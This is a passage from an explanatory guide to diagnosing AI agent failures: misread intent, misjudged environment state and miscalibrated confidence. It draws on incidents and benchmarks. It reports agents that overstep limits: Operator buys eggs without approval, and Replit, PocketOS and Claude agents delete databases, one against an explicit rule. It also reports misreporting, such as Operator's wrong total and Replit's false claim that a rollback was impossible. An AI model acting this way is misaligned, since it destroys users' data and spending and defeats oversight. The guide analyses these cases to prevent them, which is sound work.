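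A link to a source does not guarantee that a claim is true. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of 1,826 citations from the search service Perplexity. For 34.7% of them, the linked page would not open or contained none of the cited figures. Some of those pages may have moved, so 34.7% is not a fabrication rate. A second audit found that Perplexity's product recommendations relied heavily on a network of 215,128 machine-generated pages, so a working link may still lead to an invented claim.

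One remedy is to train the model to abstain when it would otherwise guess. An instruction alone may not be enough. DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew. Training can also increase hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

Developers can also add software that withholds an answer when the model seems uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing the questions with the highest semantic entropy made the remaining answers more accurate. Such software still lets through false answers that a model repeats consistently. To catch more of those, Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions, adding a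 much larger Llama model raised the detector's score from 0.83 to 0.88, a modest gain given that the larger model has to run on every answer.

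## Misread intent

If the photographer's assistant had taken "copies" to include edited versions, its only false belief would have been about what she wanted. Everything it believed about the disk would have been true, so checking for invented facts would not have saved her pictures.

### Meaning, purpose, limits and permission

Some words, such as "copies" and "concise", have more than one reasonable meaning. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a concise summary", which people may interpret differently, with a request for a three-sentence summary.

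A system can also understand every word and be wrong about why someone is asking. A parent asks for the usual dose of ibuprofen, and the assistant gives the adult dose. The dose is correct for adults, but the parent was asking about a four-year-old.

Users often leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention. For example, an office manager asks an agent to free the meeting room on Friday morning, and the agent cancels the fire inspection booked there.

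The remaining error is to assume permission that nobody gave, as when an assistant sends a reply that the user only wanted drafted. In a security exercise, a model wrongly assumed that a real company was in scope.

A missed limit can look like an assumed permission, since in either case the office manager could complain that nobody had allowed the agent to cancel an inspection. Telling them apart is most useful when the log contains something that resembles consent, such as a saved password or an earlier "go ahead", because the investigator can then check whether the agent relied on it.

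### Knowing the wish and disregarding it

An agent may understand what the user wants and do something else, as Replit's agent may have done when it deleted the database during a code freeze. If so, correcting its understanding would not have prevented the deletion. The best evidence that an agent disregarded the user's wishes comes from before the action, for example if it writes that the user wants to approve all purchases and then places an order without asking.

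An agent that could have recognised the ambiguity but guessed is harder to classify. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were just asked the questions, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so about 5% of the time.

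These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Still, the gap matters for diagnosis, because a model that agrees afterwards that a request was ambiguous may not have considered a second meaning when it acted.

Sometimes an agent notices that a detail is missing and makes it up. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a common failure among agents working with simulated shopping, email and music apps. The agent ends up wrong about what the user wanted, but the false belief starts with the invented detail, so fabricated content is a better label than misread intent.

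### Restating the request

The test for misread intent is to restate the request without the ambiguity, run it again, and see whether the harmful action goes away. For the photographer, an investigator could do this on a restored copy of her disk:

1. Give the assistant her original words perhaps 20 times, and count the runs in which it deletes the edited pictures.
2. Change only the unclear phrase, so that "delete copies" becomes "delete files that are identical to another file", and run it another 20 times.
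3. As a control, reword the request without making it clearer, for example as "remove any copies you find".

If the deletions are common in steps 1 and 3 but disappear in step 2, the assistant probably misread the request. If they continue in step 2, it may have misjudged what was in the folders, made a slip or disregarded the request.

The new wording should express what the user meant without forbidding the harmful act. An assistant told "Do not delete my edited pictures" would learn that the folders contain edited pictures, which could also correct a false belief about the disk. A strongly worded ban might also restrain an assistant that had understood the original request and disregarded it.

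Testing for rare failures takes more runs. If the assistant deletes the pictures in one run out of 50 whatever the wording, a set of 20 runs will have no deletions about two times in three.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a large scale. They built 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour could be attributed to the wording. Some versions named the exact object to change, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects.

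When agents acted, they chose a wrong target in 9.6% of runs if the request named the object and in 75.1% if the reference was among the vaguest. Agents acted less often on vague requests, but even counting the runs in which they did nothing, the share with a wrong target rose from about 7% to about 45%. Because some errors remained even when the request named the object, an investigator should not expect restating the request to remove every failure.

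Ji and colleagues report that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task needed. This headline figure counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

### Operator and the $31 eggs

In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. According to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address. He also logged in to grocery delivery services for it, which gave it access to his saved credit cards.

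Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said Operator could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved to Instacart instead, and while he was away from his computer it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the purchase, but gave the total as $19.68.

Operator may have misread "find". People who say "find me a taxi" usually want the taxi, and Fowler had specified delivery. Operator may also have assumed it had permission to buy, since it had his address and logins, and he had just encouraged it to fill a basket. Neither mistake would explain its choice of eggs, because a $13.19 carton with a $3 priority fee was a bad choice whether Fowler wanted to buy cheap eggs or only to find them.

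Alternatively, Operator may have understood the request and pressed the order button expecting to see a final price, which would be a misjudged environment state. Operator made a similar error in another of Fowler's tests, when it missed a minus sign and reported a $13 saving on his internet plan as a price of $13.

Even if Operator believed that Fowler wanted to buy the eggs, it should have stopped to ask. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, that Operator should seek approval before submitting an order. The company told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter confirmation and better detection of ambiguous situations.

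An investigator with access to that version of Operator could test the two failures separately. They could ask it to "tell me the lowest price for a dozen eggs, delivered, so that I can decide whether to buy" to see whether the original wording led to the purchase, then ask it outright to buy eggs to see how often it placed an order without approval. Without such tests, the public record supports only "misread intent: potential".

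### What users later say they meant

The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page summarises Fowler's request as one for "a price comparison". That is a reasonable summary of what he wanted, but his wording was less clear. If Operator had bought eggs for $6 and he had been pleased with them, the same request might have been described as a grocery order.

Once someone knows that an action caused harm, hindsight makes the interpretation behind it look unreasonable, and it becomes hard to remember that the words allowed it. This can happen to an honest user. The photographer may say that she meant exact duplicates when she had not thought about her edits at all. Her statement may be a good guide to what she would have said if the assistant had asked, but it isn't evidence that she had made this clear.

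What a user typed and did before the harm deserves more weight than a later explanation. Fowler's remark about checking the final price, for example, suggests that he was still comparing. The investigator can also show the request to ten people who don't know what happened and ask what they would do. If four of them would buy the eggs, the request was ambiguous, even if the user now thinks it was clear.

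### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations, and doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the top of the normal range is 7.3. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. He said he had done so after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet.

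Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, did not have the patient's conversation log. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume that a medical professional would have asked.

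The experiment by Eichenberger and colleagues shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could suggest bromide to someone who gave no purpose. The suggestion is sound as chemistry, so the danger came from applying it to food. But the experiment can't show what the man typed, whether he mentioned his diet, or what ChatGPT replied. He gave his account while recovering from psychosis during a three-week hospital stay. The researchers report only the vague question, not a version that mentioned food, so they completed only half of a restated-request test.

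404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* describes a journalist who came closer to completing it. When asked "what can chloride be replaced with?", ChatGPT named sodium bromide and asked whether the journalist had a specific context in mind. When the journalist added "in food", it suggested salty foods such as MSG and liquid aminos instead, but never warned against eating bromide. ChatGPT dropped the harmful suggestion once the purpose was clear, which is consistent with it having misread the purpose at first. However, this was only one attempt, in August 2025, and probably used a different version from the one the man had used.

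Other attempts produced different answers. In Ars Technica's *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* (2025), ChatGPT sorted the possible replacements by purpose and listed bromide only for cleaning and disinfecting.

The case report says the man had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". This makes the diagnosis harder, because the qualification could be part of ChatGPT's answer or the doctors' own comment. A news report in the AI Incident Database presents it as something the man had read. If that is correct, ChatGPT may have answered the question accurately, and the false belief that bromide was safe to eat was the man's. If the doctors added it, ChatGPT may have treated a question about diet as one about chemistry. The label should again be "misread intent: potential", and should change only on evidence from the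 log.

### How often agents notice a gap in the request

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when different parts of a request are unclear. For each of 48 computer tasks, they wrote a complete request and six versions in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. They tested these with five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), making 20,160 runs in total. They scored every run against the complete request, including limits that the agent had not been told about.

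| Limits in the request | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that crosses an unstated limit can therefore look as successful as one that respects it, so a log that ends with "task complete" is no evidence that the agent understood the request. However, Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that could break the limits, and a person with the same instructions might have used them too, so the 4.7% doesn't measure how well agents read people's intentions. When nobody could reasonably have known about a limit, the agent still has a false belief about what is allowed, but the fault lies mainly with the request.

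When the goal was missing, only 13.8% of runs finished the task, and most of the runs stayed within the limits. Agents seem to notice a missing goal more easily than missing instructions about what to leave alone.

An obvious gap may also be safer than a vague phrase. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from workplace and programming tasks. They found that replacing a detail with something like "the file" could be especially damaging because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could prompt them to ask. Huang and colleagues' results partly support this. Agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but they asked more useful questions. Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers to those questions would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and only from 25.0% to 31.6%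 when it was ambiguous.

The damage a wrong guess could do also has little effect on whether agents act. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, they acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. How often they asked depended mostly on the model. With the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

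A test made up only of unclear requests would reward an agent that always stopped to ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other, and the two differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent must handle both tasks correctly to score, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. That figure also covers problems such as broken tools and conflicting evidence, so it doesn't measure misread intent alone. Some agents objected only after acting, as when they cancelled a flight and then noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

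### What asking costs

The most direct remedy is to ask the user. In one set of Pu and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the incomplete requests without help and on 78% when it could question a simulated user, compared with 100% on the original requests. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 tasks that required clarification, approval, or a new plan when the original was impossible. It completed 41.8% when it had to ask for the missing information and 78.1% when it had the information from the start, so much of the difficulty was in finding out what the user wanted.

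Chen and colleagues found that some agents asked more questions but did worse, because the questions were irrelevant or the agents misused the answers. An agent might forget an earlier requirement after getting a helpful reply, or ask several questions at once and mix up the answers.

Each question also interrupts someone. Fowler saw Operator's constant pausing for information as one of its biggest limitations. To study this trade-off, Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user, with 300 runs for each. It asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The questions raised its score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124.

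Just telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training that rewards a model both for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. The harness may also matter. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same Codex model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another, perhaps because OpenAI's harness made asking easier.

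Restating the plan takes only one interruption per job, and it can reveal a misunderstanding that the agent hasn't noticed. But the plan has to be concrete. The photographer would probably approve "I will delete the duplicate folder", because it repeats her own ambiguity. She would not have approved "I will delete Wedding-2, including 212 edited pictures that exist nowhere else". There is less direct evidence for this remedy than for asking, and people may not read plans carefully. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals are surely careless, but most of the proposed actions may have been fine.

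The easiest remedy is for users to state the permitted actions and data in advance, because this interrupts nobody once the job has begun. Huang and colleagues recommend it because agents seldom ask about unclear limits. They estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would raise success by only about 3 percentage points when limits were ambiguous or missing. Naming the exact file or system to change is similarly easy and, judging by Ji and colleagues' results, prevents many wrong guesses.

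But users can only state the limits they think of, and the photographer might never have thought to mention her edits. A stated rule can also fail, as OpenAI's did when Operator bought the eggs. This is one reason to have software enforce confirmation before irreversible actions.

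## Misjudged environment state

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still delete the wrong files because it is wrong about what is on the disk. This happened in the version of the photographer example where the assistant compared the folders at nine o'clock and deleted one at eleven, when the comparison was out of date.

### How an agent pictures its surroundings

An agent gets information about its environment only as text. The harness runs a command, such as one that lists a folder, and adds the result to the transcript. The model writes its next command from that transcript and gets no new information between commands. Its picture of the system, which Leveson would call its process model, therefore combines readings from different times with assumptions about everything it hasn't read.

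An agent can misjudge the state of its environment when a command fails and it carries on as though the command had worked. Sometimes the harness causes this mistake. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, one programmer describes coding tools that didn't report whether a command had failed, or that cut off so much of its output that the rest was useless.

Old readings can drop out of the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. Another programmer in the thread says that GitHub Copilot mangled a file, deleted it and tried to rewrite it from memory, but by then the context no longer held enough of the original.

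An accurate reading of the environment can also become outdated. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that ran a script to edit about 54 code files. The script opened each file for writing, which empties it, before reading its contents. The program had built successfully before the script ran, but that only showed that the code used to work.

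A test database usually has the same tables as the live one, and the only visible difference may be a few characters in its address. Some models have even mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

An agent may also be wrong about what its credentials allow. Suppose someone gives an agent a key to read sales figures, but the key also permits deleting the table that holds them. The agent could read the figures many times without learning that it can delete the table.

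### The Gemini CLI file loss, command by command

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. Gupta is a product manager and not a developer, according to the technology news site Slashdot. He asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and to move its files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating the new folder one level up, on Gupta's desktop, and moving everything there.

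Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes the main steps after reading the transcript, and the Hacker News thread quotes some of the commands. Together they allow a reconstruction:

| Command | What Gemini took to be true beforehand | What the disk probably held |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | The folder doesn't exist yet | The same |
| Move everything into the new folder | The new folder exists | No new folder |
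| Move the remaining subfolders one by one | The loose files are in the new folder | The loose files are in neither place |
| List the old folder | Everything is in the new folder | Nothing is in either place |
| Reverse the move | The files are waiting in the new folder | No new folder and no files |

Gemini's belief about what was on the disk stopped matching the actual contents between the first command and the second. Everything Gemini did next would have been reasonable if the folder had existed.

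Gemini checked its work by looking in the wrong folder. The old folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or destroyed everything, so finding it empty was little evidence that the move had worked. Gupta discovered the loss when he looked for the new folder on his desktop.

The missing folder suggests that the first command failed. Gemini later wrote that the command had "likely failed silently", but an agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. A command that fails to create a folder normally returns an error code. If the code reached Gemini, Gemini ignored it. If the harness dropped the code, Gemini had no warning, though it could have tried to list the new folder.

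Even that may have been impossible. Gemini wrote that its security limits stopped it from searching outside the project folder, and one commenter suspected that the same limits had stopped it from creating the new folder. An agent that can't read the location it is writing to can't check its work there, and should stop before moving anything.

How the files disappeared is still unclear. Gupta argued that because no folder named "anuraag_xyz project" existed, Windows gave each file that name in turn, and each one overwrote the last. He added that he knew almost nothing about these Windows commands and had written the analysis with an AI's help. Several commenters doubted his explanation. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name, and another that one file should have survived under the new name, but the listing showed none. A third thought Windows would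 have created the missing folder. Another guessed that the harness had deleted the files because their destination was off limits.

The public databases don't reflect this dispute well. AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reproduces a news report that presents the overwriting as fact, while the summary in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* adds "allegedly". OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), which a model wrote, attributes the harm to "hallucinated shell commands". It combines Gupta's loss with separate security flaws, so the phrase may partly describe those. The phrase is misleading for Gupta's files, because the commands for creating a folder and moving files are real, and Gemini was wrong about what the first one had done.

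The diagnosis doesn't depend on how Windows handled the files, because in each case Gemini would probably have stopped if it had detected that the folder was missing. The right label is "Misjudged environment state: potential", and a log with the first command's error code would change "potential" to "known".

### Finding the first mismatch

The same comparison can be made for any agent with a reasonably complete log:

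1. List the agent's commands in order, each with the output and error code that the model received.
2. Beside each command, write what the agent took to be true just before running it. If the agent didn't write this down, use what the command presupposes. Moving files into a folder, for example, presupposes that the folder exists.
3. Beside that, write the actual state at that moment, using server logs, backups and file timestamps. Where there is no evidence, write "unknown".
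4. Find the first row where the two differ, and ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been right on that point. If it would, go on to the next mismatch.

Step 4 is needed because long jobs involve many harmless mismatches. An agent may be wrong about a file's size for an hour while nothing depends on that size.

What the agent believed about its environment just before the harmful command matters most. If those beliefs were accurate, the investigator should look for another cause, since the agent may have mistyped the command, not known what it does, or lacked permission to run it. If they were already wrong, the investigator should next find out where the correct information was at that moment.

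Sometimes the transcript contained the correct information and the agent ignored it. One programmer in the Hacker News thread gave Claude a to-do list on which the database code was already marked as done. Claude deleted the finished files and started rewriting them. When the programmer asked why, Claude answered that it had seen files in the directory and deleted them.

In other cases, the agent could have found the truth by running one more command. The photographer's assistant had nothing in its transcript about her ten o'clock edits, but it could have compared the folders again at eleven. Sometimes the agent had no way to find out, for instance because the harness had discarded an error message. An investigator should record these cases separately because they need different fixes. An extra check would have helped the photographer's assistant, but it might not help an agent that disregards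 what it reads. A harness that discards error messages needs to be repaired.

Step 3 is usually the hardest because a log records what the agent looked at, and the error often involves something it didn't look at. The investigator may have to reconstruct the true state from a backup, and a backup from the night before is little help in working out what changed that morning.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody asked for

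Four deletions in 2026 got similar headlines but did not all have the same cause. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Mallett reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

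In an explanation published by founder Jer Crane, the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything: "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the ...". The agent had also reportedly ignored a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission.

The quoted explanation gives a motive but doesn't identify a false belief about the system. The agent may have thought the database was a test copy, or that its credentials could only affect a test system, and either would be a misjudged environment state. It may instead have known the data was live and assumed that the task of fixing the credentials permitted what it did, which would be misread intent. Or it may have understood both the data and the rule and gone ahead anyway, in which case there is no false belief of this kind.

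The most useful evidence would be whatever the agent read about the database before deleting it. If it had just read a page of real customers' bookings, it is much less likely to have mistaken the database for a test copy. Until that evidence is available, misjudged environment state and misread intent should both stay at "potential".

### Claude Opus 5: which database, or which option?

In July a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's database. Antipov (2026) gives the technical details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), which takes its title from the agent's admission. The developer had connected Claude directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

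Claude used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To compare a database's intended structure with its history of changes, Prisma uses a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the recorded changes. Claude ran this comparison but gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the outdated set didn't include them. Backups restored only part of the data.

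Antipov says that Claude mistook the live database for a temporary one, which would be a misjudged environment state. But the command fits two other explanations equally well. Claude may have known that the address was the live database's but not that Prisma empties the shadow database, which would be missing knowledge. This is quite plausible, because the command's name, `migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison. Or Claude may have meant to give a different address and pasted the wrong one, which would be a slip.

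An investigator could first ask the same version of Claude, in 20 fresh conversations, what Prisma does to a shadow database. If Claude usually answers that Prisma empties it, missing knowledge becomes a less likely cause, though a model can know something when asked and fail to use it during a task. The log could then help distinguish confusion from a slip. If Claude wrote "I'll use the scratch database" just before the command, that would suggest confusion if it had used that name for the command's target address all along, and a slip if a real scratch database existed at another address.

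### 48,218 files and a professor's lecture notes

The September case fits this category best, though the evidence is rather thin. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer lost 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had described the loss on Reddit and later deleted the post. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told Claude Code to change only a test copy, and that a directory junction led Claude Code to misread where the copy ended.

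A junction is an entry in a Windows folder that leads to another folder. Presumably the test copy contained one that led to the live project, so files that appeared to be in the copy were the originals. The AI would then have falsely believed that everything under the folder belonged to the test copy. That is a misjudged environment state, and the belief would have been false before the first deletion. The standard Windows directory listing marks junctions, so one command would probably have revealed it.

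But Claude may have seen the junction and wrongly expected the delete command to leave the linked files alone. The mistake would then come from missing knowledge about the command, much as in the Prisma case. Because the original post is gone and only a short summary of the cause is available, the label is "misjudged environment state: potential".

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus on 4 November, according to Cross. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) says Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some older notes. Karpenko's *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (2026) quotes a post in which Baude says the deletion happened while he was at lunch. He got the files back from Dropbox.

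Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* quotes Claude as admitting, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The carelessness may have been, for example, mistaking the originals for temporary copies Claude had made itself, believing it had already saved the new versions, or typing the wrong folder name. The first two would be misjudged environment states and the third would be a slip. The admission isn't evidence for any one of these over the others, so it would be premature to give this case even a "potential" label.

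Govorit Moskva's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that Baude published his exchange with Claude. Anything Claude wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than its later admission, and the commands it ran would be better evidence still.

### When the agent was right about the disk

Some of the largest reported losses may involve no false belief about the disk. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user describes asking the agent to move a project to another drive. After the move succeeded, the agent decided to delete the old folder, which it correctly believed was empty. But it got the quotation marks in the command wrong, and Windows began deleting the whole drive. The user lost about 200 gigabytes.

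*[Windows] Agent Shell* describes a similar accident on 28 July 2026 and includes the command and timings from the log. The agent tried to remove one temporary folder, but the command ran across the drive for 41 seconds and left that folder in place.

The first-mismatch test shows nothing wrong just before the harmful command in these reports. The agent either slipped or didn't know how Windows parses quotation marks. An investigator could find out which is more likely by asking the same model to write the same command 20 times. If it makes the same error in most attempts, it probably lacks the knowledge, whereas a single error would make a slip more likely.

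An apparent coding error can also come from a misjudged environment. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* describes a script written for one command shell, bash, that ran in another, zsh. The two shells handle some text patterns differently, and the renaming overwrote 883 files. The user blames only the script. But if the agent wrote it for bash because it thought it was working in bash, it had misjudged its environment, and it could have identified the right shell with a single command.

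### How well the remedies work

Gupta's analysis recommends **reading back after each change**, and Gemini's empty-folder check shows that it matters what the agent reads. The check has to give a different result if the change failed. For a move, the safest order is to copy the files, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose each change has a chance *q* of failing unnoticed, and reading back catches a share *c* of those failures. The chance that at least one failure gets through in *t* changes is

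1 − (1 − q(1 − c))ᵗ

If *q*, the chance that a change fails silently, is 1% and the agent never reads back, the chance of at least one unnoticed failure in 50 changes is about 39%. If reading back catches nine failures in ten, that chance falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be in practice. A harness that discards one error message probably discards others, and an agent that misreads an output may also misread the check.

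Reading back also comes too late for changes that nobody can undo. A file count after the bulk rename would only have revealed the loss, but checking beforehand that the 883 files had 883 different new names could have prevented it.

**Labels for live systems.** A label works best where the agent will see it when writing the command, such as in the database's address. A warning in the instructions forty commands earlier is easier to overlook. Labels can also go out of date. If a team starts using its test database for real customers but keeps the old name, the agent could mistake live data for test data.

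Knowing that a system is live may not make an agent much more careful either. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, the possible damage hardly affected how often agents acted. So it makes sense for software to check the label too and refuse destructive commands on anything marked as live unless a person confirms them.

Antipov recommends that agents first produce a plan and a preview of the changes. A preview helps if someone would recognise the mistake in it. In the September case, the preview might have listed the live files under the test copy's folder, because the junction made them appear there. The number of files might have been the only clue. The state can also change after a preview, so the agent should apply the changes straight away or run the preview again.

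People can also misjudge the commands they approve. A reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, warns that a chain of commands can look like a harmless copy but end with a deletion. It advises Windows users with personal data to stop commands from running automatically, or at least to require approval for any that delete or move files.

**Narrower credentials** are the strongest of the four because they work even when the agent's beliefs about its environment are wrong. If Claude had only had read access to the live website's database, Prisma could not have emptied it, whether Claude had confused two databases, misunderstood the option or pasted the wrong address. Claude did need write access to repair the database's structure, as the developer wanted, but it could have done that on a separate test database, and the developer could have applied the result to the live one.

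Restricted accounts can also protect files. Windows checks permissions on the real files behind a junction, so an account with access only to the test copy could not have deleted the live project. These accounts take work to set up, and agents will sometimes stop because they lack access they legitimately need. An agent that runs into a limit may also try to get around it, as the PocketOS agent did when it tried to "fix" a credential mismatch, so it shouldn't be able to find broader credentials in the project's files.

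None of these measures restores what an agent has already deleted. Vanlightly recommends backups that the agent can only read, and logs that record each operation before it happens. He also doubts that an agent that has misjudged its environment should try to repair the damage. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, it told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

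## Miscalibrated confidence

Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin flatly that a rollback was impossible. It was wrong, and its certainty gave him no reason to try one. If it had said that a rollback would probably fail, its belief would still have been false, but he would have been less likely to lose his data. An investigator can't blame the agent's confidence on the basis of this case alone, because judging confidence takes many cases.

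### What calibration means

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*,

Pr(right | confidence = p) = p

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a tax assistant answers 200 questions and gives its confidence each time:

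| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points too high |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | None |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points too low |

The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example, it is (100 × 18 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 5) ÷ 200, or 10 percentage points. Real confidence levels vary more, so researchers sort them into ranges called bins. The result depends partly on where the bins begin and end.

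A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The tax assistant could do this by always saying "68%", but nobody could tell which of its answers needed checking. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

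### Internal probability, stated confidence and tone

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and on a multiple-choice question these probabilities show how strongly it favours each option. If someone asks the model how sure it is, it writes a number, which may differ from its internal probability. Its wording is a third indication of confidence, since "this is" conveys more certainty than "this may be".

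The confidence a model's text expresses can differ greatly from the probability the model assigns. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday might give each date a probability of about 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. If it then writes "3 July", the reader sees a plain statement of fact. Kalai and colleagues admit that stating the probability would sound odd, and suggest that a model could instead hedge, leave out the detail or ask a question.

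An investigator should look first at the form of confidence that led to the harm. If a person relied on a chatbot's answer, this is usually the answer's tone; for an agent, it is whatever led it to act without checking further. Companies often don't give outsiders a model's internal probabilities, so most of the evidence below concerns numerical confidence estimates in models' answers.

The confidence a model states also depends on when someone asks for it. In one example from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a model gave a software task a 45% chance of success before any work began, and 82% after reading a plausible but faulty fix. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. Asking an agent after an incident is therefore a poor way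 to find out how sure it had been.

### Whether confidence is a source of error

The main argument against calling confidence a source is that a source, by definition, explains how the false belief arose, and being too sure of something doesn't explain that. In one version of the photographer's story, the assistant compared only the names and number of the files. Because of this poor check, it wrongly believed the folders matched, so it misjudged the state of the environment. On this view, its certainty explains only why it didn't look further.

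The counterargument is that doubt alone would have prevented some harms. Suppose a patient's symptoms point to one illness six times in ten and to another four times in ten. A medical chatbot presents the likelier illness as settled, and the patient skips the test that would have revealed the other. The chatbot had all the available facts, invented nothing, understood the question and named the right illness to suspect first. Its only error was to leave out "probably", and none of the other four labels describes that. The case may also fit the definition, because the harmful belief was that the diagnosis was settled, and overconfidence produced that belief.

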